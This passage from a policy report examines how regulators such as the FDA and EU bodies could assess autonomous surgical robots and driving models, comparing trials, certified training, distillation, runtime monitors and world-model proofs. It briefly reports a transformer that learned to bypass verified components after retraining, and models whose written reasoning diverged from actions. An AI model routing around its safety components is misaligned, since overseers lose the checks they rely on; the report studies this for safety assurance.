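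Substantial equivalence means that a new device has the same intended use as an older one, called the predicate, and that any technical differences raise no new kind of safety question. The company only has to match the predicate, whatever the predicate's rate of harm, so a 510(k) needs no acceptance target. In the Medicare study by Mullens and colleagues, bile duct injuries needing repair followed robot-assisted gallbladder removal about three times as often as they followed ordinary keyhole surgery. A new surgeon-driven robot could be substantially equivalent to existing ones even if these injuries followed its use just as often.

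Some devices that move autonomously have already come through this route. Agler's examples include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which uses machine learning to track the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one centred in the picture. If it fails, the surgeon loses the view for a moment and can stop. But Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so a robot that would have needed a 510(k) needs premarket approval instead.

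A robot that chose where to cut soft tissue would probably need De Novo or premarket approval. Existing soft-tissue robots leave it to the surgeon to recognise the right duct, so a robot that did this itself would raise a new safety question. A De Novo decision would also affect later devices, because the first robot could serve as their predicate. If FDA accepted weak evidence for the first robot to clip a duct, a second company could cite that robot in a 510(k) submission.

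### Thirty patients for a surgeon-driven robot

The trial of Johnson & Johnson's Ottava is a recent example of the clinical evidence that FDA accepts. FDA authorised Ottava, a robot that a surgeon controls from a console, in July 2026, reportedly after a trial in 30 patients. Even if none of the 30 had complications, the result would be consistent with a complication rate of up to 9.5%, so a trial of that size is too small to measure the rate of duct injuries, which occur after fewer than 1% of operations.

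A small trial is easier to defend for Ottava than for an autonomous robot. Bench tests can show that the arms follow the surgeon's hands, and the surgeon's ability to tell one duct from another doesn't depend on the robot. The trial mainly has to show that the parts work together in living patients. If a model chose the duct, the same 30 patients would be the only evidence from people about its judgement. A limit of 0.3% would require about 1,000 clean operations.

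Another weakness is that FDA cleared robots for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate removal, based on only 30 days of follow-up. The agency acknowledges that nobody has established how the robots affect survival or recurrence. Thirty days would reveal most bile leaks, but a bile duct narrowed by a clip can take months to cause symptoms.

Reports of problems collected after a device is sold don't fill the gap well. FDA writes that most reports it receives about surgical robots concern malfunctions such as broken components, and that reports can be duplicated, incomplete or wrong. Confirming from a report whether the device caused an injury is often hard. The reports also don't include the total number of operations performed, so nobody can calculate from them how often problems occur.

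### A draft guidance that leaves out autonomy

On 24 September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, more than 30 years after a Sacramento hospital used a robot in a hip replacement (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). The 50-page draft covers system stability and latency, control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026).

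The draft applies to systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although FDA adds that some of the advice may be relevant to them.

Latency testing is clearly relevant to autonomous surgical robots, because the delay is the same whether a surgeon or a model is moving the tool. With the 85-millisecond delay that Yee and colleagues measured, an instrument moving at their speed limit of 50 mm/s would travel about 4 mm before it began to respond to a stop command, enough to cross the gap between the cystic duct and the artery beside it.

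Position tests carry over less well to autonomous robots. They can show that the instrument's tip goes where the surgeon's console sends it. If a model replaces the surgeon, the same tests can show that the tip goes where the model sends it, even if the model wrongly sends it to the common bile duct. Showing that the model chooses the right destination would require other evidence.

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, make the draft consistent with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. The last request matters most for autonomy, because a developer of an autonomous robot would rely heavily on animal tests and simulations and would need to know how much of that evidence FDA would accept. Limiting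 the cybersecurity requirements would be unwise if a model controls the instruments, since an attacker could then change the robot's decisions as well as interrupt them.

FDA intends to finish this guidance soon. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists it among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime and a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

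### What FDA has said about autonomy

Agler's talk of 4 August 2026 is the closest thing to an official list of concerns about autonomous devices. She places autonomous surgical tasks on the same spectrum as insulin pumps that adjust their own dose and ventilators that regulate themselves. The benefits she describes include more consistent work, less staff fatigue, and access to procedures in remote places or on the battlefield.

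The first risk she lists is that a machine may make an error before anyone can stop it. She also lists the risks that the machine may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy, and that clinicians may defer to it when it is wrong or lose track of what is happening to the patient. Relying on a surgeon to take over has the same weaknesses.

Agler proposes that developers find mitigations that reduce each new risk to "an acceptable level". The possible mitigations she lists are mostly ways of producing evidence: user tests, bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, precision measurements, and algorithm validation. There is no numerical threshold for "acceptable" on the slide, so a company could do all of these studies and still not know what result would be good enough. She therefore advises developers to approach FDA early.

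FDA also arranged a public workshop for 2–3 December 2026 on robots with autonomous or remotely operated functions. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience to help it evaluate benefits and risks. According to Medmarc, the planned topics included terminology, technical considerations and future policy. FDA is not close to setting a numerical limit on duct injuries, since it is still asking for views on terminology.

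Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a research agency in the same department as FDA, will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels. Some of the funded teams could be ready to apply for human trials before FDA has written down what an application should contain.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

FDA's most detailed ideas about assessing foundation models appear in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no evidence requirements. FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) believe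 that new legislation would almost certainly be necessary for that.

The FDA counts a device as generative if generative methods or models are integral to its output or function, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model seems to fit that definition. But most of the discussion concerns software that talks to patients or advises clinicians.

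The paper describes risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the steps as non-directive information, information that directs someone to act, supervised action and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how severe the harm would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. In Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the examples of autonomous action are prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. Placing surgical functions on the axes therefore takes some judgement:

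| Function in gallbladder surgery | Independence | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Names the current step on a screen | Non-directive information | Usually none |
| Highlights a tube and advises the surgeon to clip it | Action-directing information | Duct injury, if the surgeon follows the advice |
| Moves the camera to follow an instrument | Autonomous action | A brief loss of view |
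| Places a clip after the surgeon approves | Supervised action | A misplaced clip, usually removable before the cut |
| Cuts without asking | Autonomous action | Permanent injury |

The second and third rows show why the FDA needs both axes. A camera arm that moves on its own can do little damage, but a system that only gives advice can lead a surgeon to cut the wrong duct. Neither axis measures how long a person has to intervene. A surgeon who approves a clip while the robot is paused and one who watches for a bad cut while it runs at full speed would both count as supervising, but the second has far less chance to prevent harm.

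Arnold & Porter also report that FDA is considering whether a tool is riskier when used by a generalist than by a specialist. This matters for surgery because an autonomous robot would be most valuable in a hospital with no experienced gallbladder surgeon, where the person supervising it would also be least able to spot a mistake.

### Assessing a robot like a physician

FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating devices before sale, modelled loosely on how clinicians qualify. The first part, benchmarking, would test the device outside the clinic on areas such as clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and communication, and, for systems that act, on the ability to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The second part, clinical confirmation, would check performance on real cases. Depending on the risk, this could mean running the device on old patient records, having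 clinicians judge its outputs, conducting a prospective study, or using "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care without affecting it.

FDA justifies the analogy by arguing that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Nobody could test every scenario for a generative model either. But examiners can test just a sample of a doctor's knowledge because they know from long experience which abilities people tend to have together. A trainee who can explain where the cystic duct joins the bile duct has usually also learned to look for the junction before cutting. In a foundation model, explanation and action can be inconsistent, as they were in Alpamayo-R1 when NVIDIA's researchers rewarded only its written reasoning. A surgical model could likewise pass a written anatomy exam and still clip the wrong tube.

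Movement benchmarks can also mislead. In the rabbit project, the policy that best matched the surgeon's recorded motion was the most dangerous in simulation. A robot benchmark would therefore have to let the robot act, in a simulator or on tissue, and count what went wrong.

Shadow deployment would suit one part of the clip decision well, the choice of which tube to clip. During an ordinary operation, the model would process the endoscope image and record its choice, while the surgeon carried on without seeing it. The developer could collect 1,000 cases this way at no risk to the patients. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, though only some were gallbladder removals. Because the surgeon and model may be misled by the same visual illusion, the developer couldn't judge the model by the surgeon's choice alone. It would need an X-ray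 of the ducts or follow-up information about the patient.

Shadow deployment is much weaker evidence about movement because it can't reveal errors that build up when the robot is in control. During shadow deployment, the surgeon exposes the ducts and positions the camera, so every image the model receives follows from a competent person's last action. Once the robot is in control, a slightly poor grasp changes the next image, and after several such steps the model may receive an image that no surgeon would have created.

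Supervised training may be the more useful part of the analogy. A senior surgeon lets a trainee do harder parts of an operation as the trainee improves, and an authority could similarly allow a robot to move the camera, then hold back tissue, then place clips with approval. Each stage would provide evidence for the next before the robot made an irreversible cut. This works only if the stages test related abilities, since even ten thousand hours of steady camera work would be very little evidence that the model can recognise the cystic duct.

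### Accepting doubt now in return for monitoring later

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale, in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring might include repeated benchmarking or clinicians reviewing samples of the device's output. This is a reasonable trade for software that drafts advice, because a clinician can catch some errors and the developer can correct the rest.

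Relying on monitoring after approval does more harm when the first sign of a fault is an injured patient. Suppose FDA set a limit of 0.3% for duct injuries and ordered the company to withdraw its robot if seven occurred within 1,000 operations. A robot exactly at the limit would cause three on average and would have only about a 3% chance of being withdrawn through bad luck. A robot with a true rate of 1% would reach the seventh injury after about 700 operations on average. At 50 operations a week, that is 14 weeks, plus the time it takes to discover the injuries. This robot would also have a 13% chance of completing all 1,000 operations without triggering the rule.

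A lower threshold would protect patients sooner but lead to more good robots being withdrawn. It would help more to monitor events that come before an injury, such as the surgeon rejecting a proposed cut. These events are more common, and the company can count them without anyone being hurt. But as with takeovers in cars, a fall in rejections may only mean that surgeons trust the robot more.

### Models from another company

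Many device companies will build on someone else's foundation model. FDA's discussion paper suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which the model's developer would give FDA confidential information that device companies could refer to in their own applications. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

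A model's developer could use a master file to tell FDA what data the model was trained on and where it is known to fail, which a small robotics company may be unable to find out. FDA could also learn from the file that a robot's planner and safety monitor come from the same base model and may share mistakes. The finished robot would still need testing, because fine-tuning on surgical data changes the model's weights. Filing is voluntary, so a large developer with little medical revenue might not do it.

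### Agreeing updates in advance

A change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally requires a new submission to FDA. For changes it can foresee, a company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the company will make and test them, and how they might affect benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission. A similar compromise would suit updates to driving models.

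FDA already uses predetermined change control plans for software that interprets images. Its *CDRH New* (2026) records a June 2026 classification for radiology software whose official name includes "With Predetermined Change Control Plan". That software takes measurements from scans and does not touch the patient.

A plan for a gallbladder robot might allow the company to retrain its duct-recognition model on images from new hospitals. Each new version would have to identify the cystic duct correctly in 1,000 recorded operations that the developers had never used for training. The plan could not let the robot cut without the surgeon's approval, because that would change what the device is for.

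The test would become less reliable with repeated use. If a version just over the permitted error rate has a 5% chance of passing, and the company submits 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46%, even with new cases each time. Reusing the same 1,000 cases would also let developers gradually learn which changes improve the score on them. An independent body could hold the cases and return only a pass or fail. FDA is already asking whether outside organisations should maintain evaluation datasets.

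FDA asks how a manufacturer would detect that a third-party developer had changed the foundation model its product uses. The manufacturer of a surgical robot can mostly avoid such changes by storing a fixed copy of the weights on the robot. If the robot's planner ran on another company's servers, the model could change between two operations on the same day, and no plan written by the robot's manufacturer could prevent it.

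### The European Union

In the European Union, notified bodies do much of the work that FDA does in the United States. National authorities designate these organisations to assess products, and manufacturers choose one and pay its fees. A strict reviewer may therefore lose customers, which is also a weakness of letting carmakers choose their approval authority.

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes from I to III. A treatment device belongs in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient, as in closed-loop systems. A robot that identified the cystic duct and then cut it would arguably meet that description. Class III devices normally need clinical investigations, and the notified body examines them more closely.

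The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which, under the Act as passed in 2024, includes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. The developer must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The developer must also help those people stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system. The oversight provisions address the right problem, but a stop button and a warning don't show how many wrong cuts a surgeon would catch. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the first autonomous surgical robots could reach European reviewers before the duties apply.

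The US and the EU treat updates in similar ways. In the EU, a manufacturer must have its notified body assess significant changes to a high-risk device. But under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the developer specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A company could probably write one test protocol for its retrained models and submit it to both FDA and its notified body, but the two could still disagree about the error rate at which a new version should fail.

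## What is gained and lost by demanding stricter guarantees

A regulator who distrusts a driving or surgical model can demand stronger evidence, but the strictest guarantees cover the narrowest claims. The table lists the strictest guarantees first.

| Guarantee | What it covers | Largest system shown | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network | Every input in a defined set, such as tiny changes to one image | VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The set contains the inputs that matter in use |
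| Proof about a monitor | Every path the monitor accepts, whatever model proposed it | Rules for cars following or approaching each other in a lane, with a model of any size | Measured positions are right and other drivers stay within stated limits |
| Statistical certificate | An error rate on inputs like those sampled, or the stability of one answer under small changes | Vision-language models | The sample or the assumed disturbance matches real use |
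| Operating record | Reported harm from the whole system | Waymo's fleet, over 271.3 million driverless miles | Future roads and software resemble past ones |

A proof about a network holds for every input in the set it covers, but it supports almost no claim about collisions. Waymo's record measures injuries directly but does not rule out new kinds of fault. Demanding a network proof also tends to make the network perform worse.

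### Training a network to be provable

Verifiers can rarely prove much about a network that its developers trained only for accuracy. Certified training makes the verifier's job easier. At each step, the training program uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's worst output over all permitted changes to an image, then adjusts the weights to improve that bound. Recent methods mix this with training on simulated attacks:

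loss = (1 − α) × loss under attack + α × worst-case loss from the bounds.

A larger α generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the attack term with a requirement to imitate a "teacher", a network of the same design trained only to resist attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a similar method. The table's last row comes from De Palma and the others from Melis and colleagues. Each pair of figures gives the teacher's accuracy first and the provable network's second.

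| Images | Change allowed per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Images with a proof (provable network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30% of the brightness range | 99.4% / 98.9% | 93.8% / 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten categories) | 2/255 | 88.7% / 79.2% | 72.4% / 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% / 53.7% | 42.0% / 36.7% | 35.8% |
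| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 46.8% / 40.1% | 33.2% / 31.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 40.3% / 28.2% | 25.3% / 17.9% | about 14% |

Requiring provability barely affects accuracy on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 with the larger change, it raises the error rate on unaltered images from 26% to 46%. On all the photographs, the provable network also did worse under attack. But at the smaller change on CIFAR-10, no attack of the permitted size can fool it on 65.1% of images, whereas the teacher's 72.4% holds only against the attacks that the researchers tried. When Melis and colleagues ran a verifier on the first ten images for each teacher, it proved none within 1,000 seconds. A developer who insists on proof accepts worse measured performance in exchange for protection against attacks that nobody has tried.

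The full loss of accuracy is larger, because the teachers had already lost some by learning to resist attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 attack-resistant networks with ordinary ones. Across four benchmarks, their average accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best ordinary network. These gaps can't simply be added to those in the table, because most of Bunzel's networks are larger than the seven-layer ones that Melis and colleagues and De Palma trained. None of the figures comes from a driving or surgical model, so we don't know how much accuracy those models would lose if their behavior had to be provable.

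### Shrinking a model until someone can check it

Another approach is to keep the large model as a teacher and distil it into a model small enough to verify. Modest shrinking seems to reduce performance only slightly. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) reports reducing a driving planner from 8 billion parameters to 1.7 billion. Its average path error rose by about 5%, and its collision rate on a standard benchmark rose from 0.101% to 0.138%. That increase of more than a third may be chance, because the rates correspond to only about five and seven collisions. These counts assume roughly 5,000 test cases, a figure inferred from the teacher's four formatting errors, which made up about 0.08% of its outputs.

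A distilled model can even outperform its teacher. The one in *Orion-Lite* (2026) achieved a higher driving score and responded much faster, but it kept the teacher's vision encoder unchanged, so the part that recognises a pedestrian was no easier to verify. Small models also depend on large ones for training. In *RT-VLA* (2026), a lightweight model had a driving score of 34 when trained alone and 85 when trained with a teacher.

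None of this makes a driving model small enough to verify, because at 1.7 billion parameters it is still 12 times the size of VGGNet16. To get a controller they can check thoroughly, engineers often distil a control network into a decision tree, a branching series of if-then tests. How well the tree performs depends on the task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees limited to a size of 1,024 balanced a pole almost as well as the original network, scoring 488 instead of 500. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with several joints, the score fell from 8,898 to 5,023.

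More favourable results come from easier comparisons. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a shallow tree matched the original policy's 100% success rate, but the paper calls scaling to more complex environments a significant challenge. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that simple controllers outperformed their neural teacher, but the teacher was only partly trained.

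To support a safety claim, Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the networks controlling groups of five to seven simulated drones into decision trees. They then used a model checker to test 18 properties, of which 16 held. The calculated collision probability was 0.3%, below their limit of 1%. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, so over a 200-step mission each drone's tree would disagree with its network about four times.

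Farooq and Iqbal checked the properties on the trees and relied on simulation to argue that they carry over to the networks. The simulated results for the two differed by less than 0.6 percentage points, which is acceptable against a 1% limit but is twice the collision probability itself. They also underestimate how far their calculation could be off. For seven drones, they say the total stays well below 1%, but adding their worst-case error of 1.68 percentage points to their estimate of 0.41% gives 2.09%, about twice the limit.

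A stricter way to transfer a result is to prove that the small and large networks never differ by more than ε on the input set X. Then,

if small(x) ≤ limit − ε for all x in X, large(x) ≤ limit for all x in X.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) tests this approach on a network of 4.2 million parameters, compressed to 66,947. However, proving that the two networks stay close also requires bounds on the large one, which distillation was supposed to avoid. Alpamayo 1 has about 2,400 times as many parameters as that large network.

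When only part of a network is replaced with verified components, the rest can learn to bypass them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced some of the attention heads in a tiny transformer, with about 8,000 parameters, with short programs that a solver could check. After ordinary retraining, the model performed its task again, but it had learned to bypass the programs. A carmaker that installed a verified part in a driving model would have to show that the model still used it.

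### What a cautious monitor costs

A proof about a monitor leaves the model's abilities intact, but a monitor that stops too often reduces what the model can do and causes harm of its own. Total injuries depend on both kinds of error:

injuries = missed errors × P(injury | miss) + false stops × P(injury | stop).

Suppose that half of the dangerous paths a monitor misses lead to an injury, and that one in 1,000 false hard stops leads to a rear-end crash that injures someone. All figures in this example are invented.

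| Per million hours | Missed errors | Injuries from misses | False hard stops | Injuries from stops | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser monitor | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Stricter monitor | 5 | 2.5 | 5,000 | 5 | 7.5 |

The stricter monitor misses half as many errors but leads to more injuries. A safety case could easily overlook those injuries, because the driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash. A car could follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety perfectly while other drivers regularly ran into it. Caution doesn't always lead to more of these crashes, though. Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would.

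In surgery, false alarms take up time and attention. If a monitor wrongly pauses a robot at 10% of its 17 steps, each operation has 1.7 needless pauses on average. At two minutes each, they add 3.4 minutes under anaesthetic. A false-alarm rate of 50% would add 17 minutes. The effect on the surgeon may matter more. If the model makes a real error in one operation in 100 and the monitor catches it, a surgeon working with the 10% rate sees 170 false alarms for every real one, and will probably check later alarms less carefully.

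### When the less provable system is safer

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small planner with many proven properties and a long record injures four people per million unprotected turns. A foundation model has fewer proven properties, but its developer's best estimate is two injuries per million. At these rates, a rule that allowed only the system with more proven properties would result in 20 more injuries over ten million turns.

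Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the estimate for the foundation model is badly wrong, because of a fault that the simulator didn't reproduce, and that its true rate is then 30 per million. The expected rate becomes

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 per million turns,

or 48 injuries over ten million turns. The small planner is now the better choice, even though the foundation model is still probably safer. The two are equal when the chance of the fault is one in 14, or about 7%.

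A little evidence can reverse the choice again. Because a clean record is less likely if the fault exists, Bayes' theorem implies that about 13,000 supervised turns without an injury would lower the chance of the fault from 10% to 7%. If the chance started at 50%, reaching 7% would take about 92,000 turns. This works only if the test includes the conditions in which the fault appears. Turns made in dry weather, for example, provide no evidence about a fault that appears only in heavy rain.

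A regulator who instead requires 95% confidence that the foundation model injures fewer than four people per million turns would need to see 750,000 turns without an injury. A model with a true rate of two per million would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. The stricter rule guards against an assessor who underestimates the chance of a fault, but it would often keep the safer system off the road.

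Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, raised the same issue in 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate that cannot explain how it works, and asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. If the cure rates are known, a ban is hard to defend, because one fewer patient in ten would be cured. But the example takes the rates as given, and they are difficult to establish. If the 90% came from nine cures in ten patients, the true rate could be from 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 cures in 100 patients, the range is 82% to 95%, and the argument for the AI surgeon is much stronger.

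Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who designs interpretable models, rejects the choice between accuracy and interpretability. She has argued since 2019 that people often assume a black box is more accurate without trying to build an understandable model that performs as well. Her argument is most convincing when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age and test results. In the drone study, a tree that used the drones' raw observations matched the networks only 78.2% of the time, and it took 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, to reach 97.9%. For the clip decision, the equivalent feature would be "this tube joins the gallbladder", which is what the model has to work out from the image.

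Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Even the smaller drone trees that Farooq and Iqbal describe had about 1,800 decision points each. A model checker can search a tree of that size, but no surgeon or safety assessor could understand the whole policy by reading it. An interpretable model is still preferable when it performs equally well, because people can find some faults by reading it before anyone gets hurt.

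### Proof against a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious standard, which requires a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and overestimate the danger where feasible, but it doesn't have to describe everything. The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute.

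Rules for following distance already come close to such a guarantee on a small scale. The world model consists of equations of motion and limits on braking, the specification is that the car must not hit the one in front, and the verifier is a theorem prover. For gallbladder surgery, the world model would have to include how each patient's bile ducts connect, which nobody can write down before the operation.

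Critics object that no one can prove the world model itself correct. If it omits a pedestrian, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the reasoning can be formally correct and still wrong about the street. The effect on a safety claim can be written as

P(harm) ≤ P(world model wrong) + P(harm | world model right).

A proof can reduce the last term to zero, but the probability that the world model is wrong has to be estimated from data. If testing can show only that the model is wrong in fewer than one turn in 10,000, the proof can't support a limit on harm below one in 10,000.

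Learned world models, which predict the result of an action from experience, make this worse. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe, because errors can spread into decisions and persist through updates. A planner can also select the errors. Suppose a world model wrongly rates one path in 1,000 as safe, and the planner compares 100 independent paths. The chance that at least one of them is wrongly rated is 9.5%. If that path also looks the fastest, the planner will choose it, so the car will follow bad predictions far more often than one time in 1,000.

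The objection limits what guaranteed safe AI can promise but doesn't make the approach pointless. A world model lets engineers divide a vague question about safety into assumptions they can test separately. For example, they can watch ordinary traffic to measure how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² before the automated car is ever driven. The proof still holds if an assumption errs on the side of caution, such as by assuming that other cars can brake harder than they can.

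*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models in a form that verifiers can analyse, with a measurable gap between the full model and the simplified version used in proofs. Knowing the size of this gap would help engineers decide how much margin to add. But the gap may be larger in unfamiliar situations, where the guarantee would matter most, than in the familiar ones where it was measured.

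### Which part carries the guarantee

In their October 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues call verifying unrestricted general-purpose models a valuable grand challenge, but one that "should not be a prerequisite" for using them when other parts of the system can establish safety. They propose that researchers start with tasks whose results a separate program can check, such as verifying small guardrails, then combine evidence from several components, and then certify complete systems with runtime monitors. The last stage would be trying to verify more ambitious foundation-model components directly.

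The agenda relies on the Simplex architecture to separate a model's capability from its authority. The verified fallback is deliberately less capable than the model, but this reduces performance only while the fallback is in control. If certified training made the main model less accurate, it would be less accurate all the time.

This seems to contradict Kwiatkowska and Zhang, who write that provable guarantees on critical autonomous decisions are essential where a wrong decision could do serious harm. But the disagreement depends partly on what counts as the decision. If it is the path the model proposes, they are asking for a proof that nobody can supply for a large driving model. If it is the movement the car actually makes, a verified monitor could provide much of what they want.

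Model complexity therefore conflicts with strict guarantees most when the guarantee has to come from the large model itself. The same proof can hold for a monitor that checks distances and speeds whether the model behind it has a million parameters or ten billion. A better model may even make a strict monitor less disruptive, because the monitor has to reject fewer proposed paths.

The conflict between provability and usefulness returns when the safety rule depends on recognition, as it does in choosing which duct to cut. For that decision, a monitor simple enough to prove correct may be too simple to be useful. The agenda doesn't solve this problem, and it includes no measured failure rates for a complete system built this way.

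DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme on the same problem called SAFRON (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments). It covers robots that follow spoken or written directions in places their designers didn't anticipate. According to DARPA, existing assurance methods are inadequate for such robots, which may hallucinate, reason with false confidence or obey manipulative instructions. The call for proposals closed on 13 January 2025 and the work is still under way, but the programme's page lists no results. SAFRON is therefore evidence that DARPA considers the problem unsolved, but it does not yet support any particular solution.

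Regulators can also vary how much freedom a system gets instead of fixing one level of strictness. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose certifying a system for a list of particular combinations of use and context, then revising the list as evidence accumulates. Testing starts in the laboratory, moves to closely supervised use in deliberately difficult conditions, and ends with monitored deployment. A system can also move back a stage.

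Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it loses its radio connection, and could land on a delivery robot on the ground. Concrete buildings make lost connections more likely, so evidence from a suburb doesn't justify flights in a city. The designer could gather more evidence in the city, or restrict landings there to rooftops, where there are no ground robots. The restriction reduces what the drone can do but removes the need to estimate how often it would land on a robot. A surgical robot's developer could similarly exclude patients with inflamed gallbladders at first, although they may have the most to gain from a better surgeon.
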